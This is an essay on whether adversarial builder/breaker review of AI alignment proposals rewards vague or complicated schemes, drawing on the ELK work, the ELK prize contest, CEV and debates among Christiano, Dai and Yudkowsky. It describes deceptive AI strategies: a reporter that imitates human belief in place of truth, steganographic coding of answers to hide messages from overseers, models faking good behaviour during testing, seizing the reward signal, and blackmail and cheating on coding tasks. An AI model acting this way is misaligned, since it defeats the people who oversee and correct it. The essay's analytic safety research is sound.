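# Does adversarial review of AI alignment proposals favour obscure ones over clear ones?

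## What does it mean to break an alignment proposal?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers intend. An alignment proposal is a method for doing this, together with an argument that it would work. Researchers publish proposals in papers and on forums, and other researchers look for a counterexample, which is a concrete, plausible situation in which the proposal, carried out as stated, gives a bad result. A proposal is broken when critics find a counterexample that its author cannot answer without changing the proposal.

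*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares the proposals on four points. Outer alignment is whether people would like the result if a model really pursued its training objective. Inner alignment is whether training would produce a model that pursues that objective, since a model could score well in training for some other reason. The other two points concern competitiveness, namely whether a developer with a lead over rivals could afford the training, and whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI. Hubinger included these because a plan to build nothing would be quite safe but would not improve the world. He settled all four points, as far as he could, by reasoning about systems that nobody had built.

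### Why argument stands in for testing

Researchers can test fixes for some alignment failures by trying them, as engineers usually do with designs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents devised training methods and tried them on small language models. For all ten failures, models trained with the top-scoring method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

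That approach needs a benchmark, and there may be no trustworthy one for systems more capable than people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely put such a system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results imply about the more capable system. The paper classes this judgement as a "fuzzy" task, meaning that it has no clear criterion of success and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Proving a theorem, by contrast, is a "crisp" task. Other sciences involve fuzzy judgements too. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light, until experiments corrected them. But an over-optimistic verdict on a powerful AI might lead a developer to deploy it before anyone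 noticed the mistake, and the damage could be irreversible.

John Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, describes two ways in which trial and error could fail. Capabilities might jump suddenly, so that the first design with the new capabilities has to be right. Or a system might behave well in order to deceive its testers, who would then see no problem to fix. The forum essay *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* goes further, arguing that community members' opinions decide what counts as good work on aligning superintelligent systems, because hard data cannot. This seems a little too strong, since experiments on present models provide evidence about some of a proposal's assumptions, although extending the results to much stronger models still rests on argument.

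### Builder and breaker

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment. His research method is to alternate between thinking of an algorithm that might produce an aligned AI and thinking of a plausible story about how the algorithm fails. The failure he looks for is "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejects an algorithm if it would be uncompetitive with the unsafe alternative, because developers would have a strong incentive to use the alternative.

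A story about how an algorithm could fail can be unlikely and still count. Christiano requires only that it not contradict anything he knows about the world, and one such story is enough to make him look for another algorithm. He sets such a high standard partly because he fears that a method suited to human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent a replacement. The standard also lets a researcher get through many ideas quickly, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it would behave in practice.

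In 2021 he guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which researchers could not tell a plausible story of egregious misalignment. He acknowledged that the figure rested largely on intuition. He thought the search was worthwhile even if it failed, because researchers would probably find simple "hard cases" that defeat every known algorithm and so show where the difficulty lies.

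The names "builder" and "breaker" come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which presents the method as a game. The builder proposes a way of training an AI. The breaker describes a test case, the builder says what the AI ought to do in it, and the breaker then describes some bad behaviour that the training could produce instead. The builder may dispute this scenario and ask for more detail, hoping to expose an inconsistency. If the builder finds one, the breaker has to come up with another scenario; otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal. One researcher can play both parts.

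In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski finds it more useful to treat the exchange between a proposal's builder and its breaker as a cooperative game than as a contest. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The breaker guards against accepting a plan that would fail, and the builder against discarding one that would work. Demski therefore wants counterexamples that eliminate as many similar proposals as possible. He even welcomes a fiddly technical objection to an informal plan, because a breaker who thought the whole plan hopeless should have given a counterexample showing that instead.

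Demski also warns against mistaking a breaker's claims for forecasts. Critics of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, often bring up an AI that seizes control of its own reward signal. They can raise this case without expecting it to happen, because their point is that the rewards cannot rule it out. An AI that aimed to control the signal could behave perfectly throughout training. A builder who finds this unlikely can still argue for the weaker conclusion that the plan is probably safe, but then has to state the assumptions that make the case improbable.

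### A worked example: the diamond and the camera

Christiano and his co-authors illustrate the game with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

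Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would then look fine even though the diamond was gone. But the predictor forecast this footage correctly, so its computation must contain information about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to honestly report the information it has, including information humans cannot check.

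The builder first proposes attaching a "reporter" to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The builder trains it on situations simple enough for human labellers to be sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes that a reporter trained to answer easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

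The breaker replies by describing two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer. In the training examples people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers differ only later, when a more capable AI finds a form of tampering that people cannot detect. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

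Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose the labellers label 10,000 examples and get 100 wrong. A perfect human simulator copies the mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, whereas a perfect direct translator matches only 9,900. Training that rewards agreement with the labels would then favour the wrong reporter.

Christiano and colleagues accept a counterexample here only if the AI understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. A missing diamond makes a good test because it leaves little room for dispute about any of the three. The builder can still object that the breaker's test case is unrealistic. It assumes that both the predictor and the humans reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by probabilistic links, and real neural networks are messier than that. Christiano and colleagues concede this but keep the counterexample,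 because the case is neither inconsistent nor physically impossible and they want a method that works whatever form the AI's reasoning takes. They do not claim that training would produce the human simulator. It is unclear which reporter would emerge, and that uncertainty is enough to break a proposal that has to work in the worst case.

The proposal is therefore broken, and the builder has to change it. One revision has a human operator run the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the results. The operator knows what happened even where an observer would not, so a reporter that imitates the observer would now lose points. The breaker answers with a reporter that checks for every trick a thorough human could think of. It would match the operator's labels and still miss tampering that exploits physics unknown to any human. The Alignment Research Center later invited outsiders to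 play the builder in a prize contest, and published entries and counterexamples in *ELK prize results*.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalised the human simulator in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model training with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs showing what affects what, what information an agent has when it acts, and what it is rewarded for. Developers can base rewards only on things they observe. For example, if an AI answers questions about the weather from reports that cover temperature, rainfall and wind, its developers cannot directly reward correct answers about sunshine. Friedl and colleagues proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The obstacle is the same one the breaker uses, that an agent that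 simulates the evaluation can do as well as an honest one. The theorem does not estimate how often training would go wrong, and it leaves open methods that examine an AI's internal workings.

### Clear, vague and complicated proposals

The breaker could answer the reporter proposal because it was definite enough to reason about. It specified the reporter's inputs, training examples and scoring rule, so anyone can deduce that a human simulator would score well. Analyzability is how easily a competent critic can work out what a proposal implies and whether it fails.

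Mark Xu, who co-authored the ELK work, writes in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* that finding a failing case is generally much easier than the other parts of such research if the researcher has a precise algorithm and a precise aim. He gives the example of methods for sorting a list. If the aim is to sort *n* items in fewer than 2*n* log₂ *n* comparisons, a critic can try a list of four, for which the limit is 16, and count. The count can't show whether the method fails if the aim is only to be "fast enough". Even when an algorithm is fully stated, Xu finds it very hard to tell what it would do in a realistic situation, which is why he works so much with toy cases.

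A proposal is clear if it is specified precisely and simply enough for a critic to work out what it would do. A proposal can be unclear because it is too vague or because it is too complicated.

A vague proposal leaves undecided some choices that its success depends on. An example is a plan to train an AI in an environment that rewards honesty and cooperation, with no description of what the environment contains.

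A complicated proposal is specified, but it has so many interacting parts that checking it takes a lot of work. An example from Hubinger's survey is imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training. In this proposal, a model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model. The same human, again with the model's help, assesses how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and training reduces the assessed risk.

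Informality alone does not make a proposal vague. Christiano and colleagues leave out many details themselves, much as a mathematician gives an informal proof expecting to be able to formalise it on request. A proposal is vague if the missing details could change the verdict on it. A proposal can also move from one category to the other. Specifying the training environment in the plan above would make the plan no longer vague, but Hubinger thought it quite difficult to understand where a complex environment with many interacting agents would lead. Agents rewarded for following instructions might become willing to accept correction, or might obey only because obedience helps them gain resources.

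This report calls a proposal "obscure" if it is vague, complicated or both. The term describes how hard a proposal is to check, not whether it is sound. If critics can break only the proposals they can analyse, does adversarial review come to reward obscurity rather than soundness? Or does an obscure proposal gain nothing by surviving, because other researchers ignore it and it never improves?

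## Why would a clear proposal be broken more often than a vague one?

The idea that clear proposals attract more refutations came up in a 2017 argument about which of two research programmes looked more promising. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Daniel Dewey (2017) explained his doubts about a programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky works. Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, one of MIRI's funders.

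MIRI's researchers wanted a complete and principled description of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. For example, they studied how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, and how it should assign probabilities to logical facts that would take too long to deduce. Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason from human examples and feedback, an idea he took largely from Paul Christiano. If researchers did little other alignment work, he gave MIRI's programme, should it mature, about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to 10% because he expected the alternative to meet most of the need. He admitted that his arguments for the alternative were loose and that little work had gone into it.

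Wei Dai, a cryptographer and a regular participant in online debates about alignment, replied that this comparison was premature. He worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. Some people, including some at MIRI, had looked into Christiano's ideas but hadn't written down their objections. Dai had tried to find difficulties himself, but Christiano seemed to be the only person working on the approach who could answer him. Dai still considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising, and objected only to using it at such an early stage as a reason to value MIRI's work less.

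Christiano accepted the basic point but saw "a large gap in concreteness" that had the opposite effect. He was already writing pseudocode and code, which gave critics something definite to attack. He also thought the known problems in his approach would appear in MIRI's. For instance, machine learning systems can be unreliable, but so can Solomonoff induction, one of MIRI's theoretical starting points. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation of the data. His last example was coherent extrapolated volition.

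### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is a goal for a very powerful AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed it as the objective for what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they were better informed and wiser, and act on that instead of simply doing what they tell it to do.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this would help him more by handing him box B, because that was Fred's volition even though he chose A. CEV applies the same idea to everyone. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would predict what an idealised version of humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster"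 and had grown up farther together. It would repeat the prediction, find the desires that converge, and build its goals from them.

In Fred's case only one missing fact separates the decision from the volition, and anyone can see what he would choose if he knew it. The definition for humanity leaves open much more, including how much more people would know, in what order they would learn it, and how much agreement counts as convergence. A critic has to fill in these details before describing a case in which CEV goes wrong, and a defender can reply that CEV was never meant to work that way.

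Christiano published some concrete definitions of idealised deliberation, and other people publicly debated whether they captured human values. He thought CEV had avoided the same objections partly because it was "sufficiently vague that it's hard to criticize along these lines", and partly because it had so many other problems that this one was not near the top of the list. He suspected that anyone who tried to define CEV satisfactorily would have to take the same approach he had.

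Dai agreed that the two approaches faced similar difficulties here, but disagreed that vagueness had protected CEV. He and others had criticised it for being vague and probably very hard to define or implement, so he thought MIRI was "not exactly getting a free pass". He assumed that Dewey had already taken the vagueness into account. An old encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, also lists "great difficulty" first among CEV's main problems.

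Both men seem right, because they have different kinds of criticism in mind. Calling CEV vague may lower people's confidence in it, but it doesn't describe a situation in which CEV gives a bad result, and it gives the author little help in choosing a better version. Christiano's definitions drew objections that did describe such situations, and he could use those objections to revise the definitions.

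### Comparing proposals by their known flaws

How many flaws critics have found in a proposal depends on how much scrutiny it has had and how many flaws each hour of scrutiny uncovers. Dai's worry was about the amount of scrutiny, and Christiano's reply was about how many flaws each hour uncovers. Both claims can be true, and if they are, a list of known flaws is a poor guide to which proposal has more flaws in total.

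If the number of flaws found were proportional to the hours spent, an hour on Christiano's approach would have to uncover ten times as many flaws as an hour on MIRI's to offset Dai's factor of ten. The required ratio is probably lower, because the first critics of an idea tend to find the easy flaws and later critics often repeat them. Online discussion is also only a rough measure of scrutiny. Christiano said only that concreteness *may* outweigh the smaller amount of discussion. Dai called this a fair point but did not know how to weigh the two factors, and neither man counted flaws. Since discussion took little effort, Dai suggested having more of it, perhaps at a workshop on Christiano's ideas.

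A flaw that critics find in a clear proposal may also be present, unnoticed, in a vague one, in which case it would be a mistake to count it against only the clear one. Christiano made this argument about capability amplification, the part of his approach that organises many copies of a weak agent to do together what one cannot do alone. This requires breaking difficult thinking down into small steps. He argued that MIRI's approach would need such a breakdown too, and a harder one, because its steps would have to be simple enough to run on transistors, while his only had to be simple enough for a person. Since a person can do anything a transistor can, a solution to MIRI's problem would also solve his.

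Dai did not see why, since MIRI's solution might turn out to be a procedure for finding the actions that score best on a given utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). That procedure would not help a person inside Christiano's system, because people do not have their values available as a utility function. The disagreement shows how hard it is to establish that two proposals share a flaw when one is unfinished. Christiano had to guess what a completed version of MIRI's approach would look like, and Dai could imagine a different one.

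MIRI's papers contained precise mathematics, and when Open Philanthropy sent five of them to outside computer scientists, Dewey found that the reviewers generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately. But the route from these results to an aligned AI was vague. In the comments, MIRI's side explained that there usually isn't a simple relationship between one of its open problems and a particular way that AI could go wrong. MIRI expected a better general understanding to help with many failures at once. That may well be a good reason to do basic research, but a critic can check every theorem and still have no definite alignment plan to look for counterexamples to.

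### How open choices block a refutation

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, has summarised the faults that Yudkowsky commonly finds in alignment plans. One is that the author never decides what task the AI is supposed to do. The author imagines a very capable AI when a critic objects that the safety measures would make the AI useless, and a weak one when a critic objects that it would be dangerous. Each answer may be reasonable alone, but the author has not described any AI that is both capable enough to be useful and weak enough to be safe.

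The author has shown that for each objection, some version of the plan answers it. A successful plan needs a single version that answers every objection, which is a stronger requirement because different objections may have been answered by different versions. An author can easily confuse the two without being dishonest, because objections arrive one at a time and each gets a good reply.

The same thing happens when an author has not decided between an AI that does limited tasks and accepts correction, and one that pursues something like CEV. The two have different problems, and the author may feel safe from both sets. Bensinger adds that details can reveal mistakes the author would be glad to fix. A plan might have the AI reason extensively about human minds, which Yudkowsky considers especially dangerous, when the task doesn't require it. Another might take too long, and its author might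 notice this only after working out what the AI is for and how soon other developers could build a dangerous one. Bensinger concedes that starting from the intended use is not the right method in every field.

A plan that leaves *n* choices open, with *k* options for each, has *k*ⁿ possible versions, so six open choices with three options each give 3⁶ = 729. A critic can break a clear plan with one counterexample, but to break this vague one the critic has to show that all 729 versions fail, because its author can keep defending it as long as one might work.

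The critic will not usually need 729 arguments, because most counterexamples depend on only a few of the choices. A counterexample that depends on *m* of them defeats all *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ versions with those *m* settings, a fraction 1/*k*ᵐ of the total. With *m* = 2 in the example above, each counterexample removes 81 versions, so the critic needs at least nine. With *m* = 0 a single counterexample is enough, which is why Demski prefers counterexamples that eliminate many similar proposals at once. The dilemma in Bensinger's summary also takes fairly little work for a critic. If the only relevant choice is between a weak and a strong AI, the critic needs only two arguments, one that the weak AI is useless and another that the strong AI is dangerous.

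This calculation assumes that the critic knows all the options and can combine them freely. Some combinations may be impossible, which makes the critic's job easier. Some choices, such as how closely a model should imitate a person, are matters of degree and have no fixed number of options. The critic's job is hardest when the author can add a new option after hearing the objection, because then no finite list of counterexamples is sure to be enough.

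A vague plan should be somewhat harder to refute than a clear one, because it claims less. The chance that at least one of 729 versions works is higher than the chance that a particular one does. But a developer has to train a particular AI, so someone would still need to find the version that works.

### Yudkowsky's critique of capability amplification

Yudkowsky met this problem when he wrote his objections to Christiano's approach, capability amplification, in March 2018. The approach uses a group of copies, which are people or models that imitate people. A new model learns to imitate the whole group, and the process repeats. Christiano hopes each round makes the system more capable without giving it bad aims.

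Yudkowsky saw "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano might mean. When he raised an objection, Christiano's answer would deal with it but, as Yudkowsky saw it, make some other difficulty worse. He granted that many objections had an answer, but he could find no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" with which the scheme worked, and he doubted that any one version answered them all.

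One variable was how exactly the model should imitate a person. Exact imitation appealed to Yudkowsky because an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. He did not think an AI trained to produce good results could be trusted in the same way. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, for example, but not to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals.

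However, imitating something exactly can be harder than outperforming it. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but needs paper and pencil to imitate one. Yudkowsky therefore expected that an AI would have to be more intelligent than people to imitate them exactly. The developers would need this dangerous system, still unaligned, before they could begin.

A looser imitation would require a less powerful AI, but might not be trustworthy. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was identical except for being five IQ points duller, but not with a model that people merely couldn't tell apart from a human, because such a model could still do harm in any way people can't detect.

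The choice of people raised a similar problem. Yudkowsky believed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things. But as he understood the proposal, each contributor could work for only a day, because collecting enough month-long training examples would be too hard, and the first agents might be less able than an average human. He doubted that such a group could invent an advanced mathematical technique unless its members carried out the steps of a program that none of them understood, in which case their good intentions would not affect the program's purpose.

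Christiano disputed parts of this picture. He agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he was not relying on it. He hoped instead to have a smarter agent oversee each model with some insight into the model's reasoning, and to develop ways to find situations where a model would behave badly. He also thought misalignment arises from specific pressures during optimisation. He aimed to start with weak agents free of these pressures and combine them without introducing any.

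Yudkowsky also objected to a scheme he remembered, which trained a million predictors and tested them against real human behaviour wherever they disagreed, because the system would need about a million times as much computation. Christiano agreed that this would be fatal, and thought even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless. But he had mentioned the scheme only as one possibility and had since become pessimistic about it. Yudkowsky had therefore wasted several paragraphs on a version that Christiano no longer favoured, although Christiano was making ordinary progress on an unfinished idea.

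This critique complicates what Christiano had said a year earlier. He had written pseudocode, and his approach may well have been more concrete than CEV, but he had not settled how good the imitation must be or how developers would check it. A proposal can describe its procedure clearly and still be vague about the conditions that make it safe. Yudkowsky also warned that he might be attacking a "straw misunderstanding" of Christiano's view. Critics of a clear proposal have much less reason to worry that they have misunderstood it.

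The critique also shows that a vague proposal can still be criticised. Yudkowsky followed the branches one at a time, which is partly why, in Bensinger's account, the result was so long and complicated. Christiano thanked Yudkowsky for giving him the benefit of the doubt by arguing against so many alternatives. But the critique did not break the proposal. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were legitimate and disagreed about how hard they would be to overcome.

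### Evasion and immaturity

Yudkowsky did not blame Christiano for having an unfinished proposal. He could not point to any MIRI paper that would align an advanced AI either, and thought it odd to expect a workable scheme already. He thought a sensible researcher would have ideas about some of the problems and would clearly identify the large areas that were still unsolved.

Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences*. They argue that ambiguity may be unavoidable when scientists are exploring a new subject, and may even help, because people who interpret an idea differently will explore more possibilities. They object to ambiguity that benefits the scientist at the expense of science, which need not be deliberate. If journals and funders favour theories that seem to fit everything, researchers with such theories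 will do well even if they all act in good faith.

One practice Frankenhuis and colleagues describe is "post-hoc precision". A researcher might claim that people in neighbourhoods with "variable" resources act more impulsively, and then find this only where resources vary over time, not where they vary from block to block. The researcher could quietly restate the claim as one about variation over time, and the data would seem to confirm exactly what the theory predicted. The alignment equivalent is an author who answers a counterexample by saying that the plan always included the missing safeguard. They don't object to such changes if the researcher makes them openly. Similarly, a builder who adds the safeguard and admits that the earlier version is broken is playing the game as intended.

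They also think reviewers often penalise precision. A grant panel may criticise one application for its planned sample size and approve another that states no sample size. The second application may have the same flaw, but its readers can't see it, which is the mechanism Christiano described. The psychologist Julia Rohrer calls this problem the "curse of transparency", meaning that the more researchers disclose, the more there is to criticise. The evidence is mainly researchers' experiences, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

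Frankenhuis and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show when ambiguity would pay. A researcher who does clear work gets a credit of 1 with probability *p*, and otherwise gets nothing. A researcher who does ambiguous work gets an expected credit of *q*, which is between 0 and 1, since such work is less valuable than a clear success but can accommodate almost any finding. Clear work costs *c*ᴸ and ambiguous work costs the smaller amount *c*ᴴ. Clear work is the better strategy only if

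*p* − *q* > *c*ᴸ − *c*ᴴ.

Suppose that *q* is 0.3, *p* is 0.5, and clear work has an extra cost of 0.25. Clear work then earns 0.2 more credit on average, which is less than its extra cost, so ambiguous work does better overall. The result depends heavily on *q*. If other researchers ignored ambiguous work, *q* would be 0 and clear work would earn 0.5 more credit on average, twice its extra cost. People disagree about how much credit a vague proposal gets in alignment research, so we can't tell from the model whether vagueness is an advantage there.

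The philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Here be Dragons* (2011) covers more extreme cases. A chapter based on his work with Johan Braeckman describes how belief systems become immune to criticism. It distinguishes "immunizing strategies", which are arguments that people bring in from outside to protect a belief system, from "epistemic defense mechanisms", which are features of the belief system itself that have the same effect. Horoscopes, for example, make predictions that can be read either specifically or very broadly. Readers remember the specific matches and fall back on the broad reading when nothing specific happens. Jehovah's Witnesses predicted that Christ would visibly return in 1873–74, and when he did not, they concluded that he had returned invisibly.

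Boudry also cites the philosopher André Kukla, who describes two opposite manoeuvres. In a "switcheroo", someone argues for a weak version of a claim and then acts as though they had established a strong one. In a "reverse switcheroo", they put forward the strong version and retreat to the weak one under attack. Kukla remarks that a person who alternates between the two can defend an indefensible position forever. The author in Bensinger's summary does something similar by alternating between a strong AI and a weak one. An alignment author may find this even easier to keep up than an astrologer does, because a plan for AI systems that do not yet exist faces only objections, whereas events eventually test a horoscope, however generously its readers interpret them.

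Defending an unfinished idea does not make someone a pseudoscientist. Boudry points out that scientists also protect their central claims with additional assumptions. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, he asks whether the additions bring theoretical progress or only prevent refutation. A similar test for an alignment proposal is whether each reply to a critic makes it more definite. Christiano's replies in 2018 mostly did. He gave up on one technique and said he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if Yudkowsky could show that either the oversight or the reliability it needed was impossible. He also suggested experiments on simple tasks to find out how far people can divide up intellectual work.

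CEV is a less clear case. Yudkowsky openly presented it as unfinished. He opened his 2004 paper by joking that it should not become badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days. But admitting that a definition is provisional doesn't make it easier to test, and 13 years later Christiano could still say that CEV was too vague for his critics' objections to apply.

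One remedy is to turn a verbal theory into a mathematical or computational model. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle notes that this forces researchers to make decisions they had left vague and exposes their unstated assumptions. It also makes the theory easier to attack. *Models*, a set of Stanford course notes, cites the observation that simple models are easy to refute because they concentrate their probability on fewer outcomes. Critics also often complain that a formal model's assumptions are unrealistic. Frankenhuis and colleagues accept that this criticism is sometimes fair, but suspect that it can also be an excuse for preferring the freedom of a verbal theory. The verbal theory may depend on equally doubtful assumptions that nobody has written down.

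### When the critics are vague

People have made the same complaint about arguments that AI is dangerous. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written for the company Mechanize, complains that the book relies on parables and analogies without clearly setting out its premises.

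Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares can fit their theory to any behaviour. The book's online appendix lists bad behaviour by existing models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic outbursts, as evidence of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that good behaviour reveals little about a model's motives, because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but not plausible without specific evidence.

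The argument about friendly behaviour is sound as a counterexample. Like the human simulator in the ELK work, it shows that good behaviour does not prove good motives. But Yudkowsky and Soares go much further and call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will be aligned with ours. That claim is a forecast, so Demski's point that a breaker need not be making a forecast can't defend it.

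A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to Barnett and colleagues, noted that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated critics who insist on only one kind of evidence. This is only partly fair, because Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and they say explicitly that they do not expect anyone to produce an existing hostile superintelligence.

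Barnett and his co-authors also find one part of the book definite enough to argue against. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which produced human tastes nobody could have predicted, such as a liking for ice cream. Barnett and his co-authors answer that evolution can only adjust the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life, while gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They therefore expect a trained model's behaviour to be much more predictable than the analogy suggests. Whether or not this reply succeeds, it addresses a specific claim, and Yudkowsky and Soares can answer it. They would find it harder to answer the charge that the whole book is unfalsifiable, just as Christiano's critics found it harder to refute his whole approach than his definition of deliberation.

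## Does repeated refutation push researchers toward complicated schemes?

When a reviewer breaks a proposal, the builder has to change it, and the easiest change is often to add something. For example, the ELK builder added a human operator, and could have added something else when that failed too. Review might therefore make proposals more complicated, as well as favouring those that were complicated from the start.

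The best record of this process comes from a contest the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in early 2022, soon after publishing the ELK work.

### The ELK prize contest

*Prizes for ELK proposals* (Alignment Research Center, January 2022) offered $5,000 for any training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had published so far. Entrants only had to force the breaker to specify something new about the test case, not solve ELK. A strategy that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

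The published counterexamples described a very unfavourable world, where translating the AI's knowledge into human terms could take arbitrarily more computation than working out what a person would believe, and where successful tampering could leave no trace for later investigators to find. A strategy had to work with all the listed features present at once, unless the entrant could argue that some were impossible or contradicted each other. If several people submitted similar ideas during the contest, the organisers could post the idea with a new counterexample, which later entrants also had to answer.

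In the first round, the organisers judged 30 proposals from 25 people. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists awards totalling $70,000, the largest of which was $20,000. By the end, the contest had received 197 proposals, and the organisers had awarded $274,000 in total, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000–20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. About one proposal in six won a prize, and the average prize was about $7,800.

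ARC then published the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the entries, with a counterexample to each family. The quality and similarity of the entries surprised the organisers. Most entrants had explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

### One family, step by step

If a thief steals the diamond and hacks the camera to hide the theft, an honest reporter changes its answer and a human simulator does not. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

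A dishonest reporter can satisfy this requirement by picking at random among the situations that a person would think compatible with the footage, using the predictor's internal state as its source of random numbers. Its answers then vary widely but reveal nothing about the diamond. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this kind got honourable mentions.

The obvious fix is to reward only variation that carries information. Many entrants proposed training a second AI to do some task using the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI did well. The most common task was to guess the predictor's activations, which are the numbers its network computes while making a prediction. Random answers would not help the second AI much, especially if it had too little computing power to work out how the reporter had chosen them.

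The breaker's answer was steganography, hiding a message inside another message. A reporter could say "the diamond is on the pedestal" or "the pedestal has the diamond on it", and use the choice as a code. With two wordings for each of 20 answers, it could send any of 2²⁰ messages, or about a million. It could also encode messages in arbitrary answers to questions that people couldn't settle. The second AI would learn the code and do well at its task, while the people reading the answers learned nothing. ARC thought such channels would almost always be available, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that failed this way.

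Other entrants had anticipated the problem. They stripped out the wording, or limited the reporter to questions with only a few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter could not make up each one separately.

To get past these rules, the reporter has to hide its message in the choice of a whole consistent story. In ARC's simplest example, the reporter can freely invent events on the far side of the moon because they have no bearing on the other questions. A builder can ban irrelevant questions, but relevant ones also leave some freedom, particularly when tampering is possible and the footage is no longer enough to establish what is in the room. The answer to whether anyone has tampered with the camera could itself help encode the message. ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this with a realistic amount of computation. It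 counted the counterexample as a substantive new assumption about the world, and gave prizes to the proposals that needed this counterexample to refute them.

### Did the prizes reward complexity?

The final version of this proposal has a reporter, a second AI, a restriction on answers and a set of consistency rules. It earned at least $5,000, compared with at most $1,000 for the version without the restriction and the rules.

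However, entrants couldn't win just by adding parts. Adding a third AI that did nothing to prevent hidden messages would have left the proposal open to the old counterexample. The restrictions that won prizes made the proposal fail in fewer circumstances. If there is a 50% chance that a reporter could hide messages in its wording, and a 40% chance that such a reporter could also hide them in a consistent story, the repair cuts the chance of this failure from 50% to 20%. That is progress, but the proposal still doesn't meet the requirement that it work in the worst case.

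The new parts may have faults of their own. Consistency rules, for instance, might penalise an honest reporter if the people who wrote the rules had an inconsistent picture of the vault. The prize criterion did not depend on how many parts a proposal had, so entrants had little reason to look for a simpler repair.

The results for another family of proposals suggest more strongly that complexity helped entrants. These entrants wanted to penalise a reporter for using too many of the predictor's activations, hoping that a human simulator would need more of them than an honest reporter. ARC replied that working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out the truth. This was almost the same as a counterexample in the original ELK work, with an identical structure, and the organisers were unsure whether it should rule out a prize. In most cases they didn't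 have to decide, because the proposals "included other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample". They didn't say whether those ingredients made the proposals any more likely to work.

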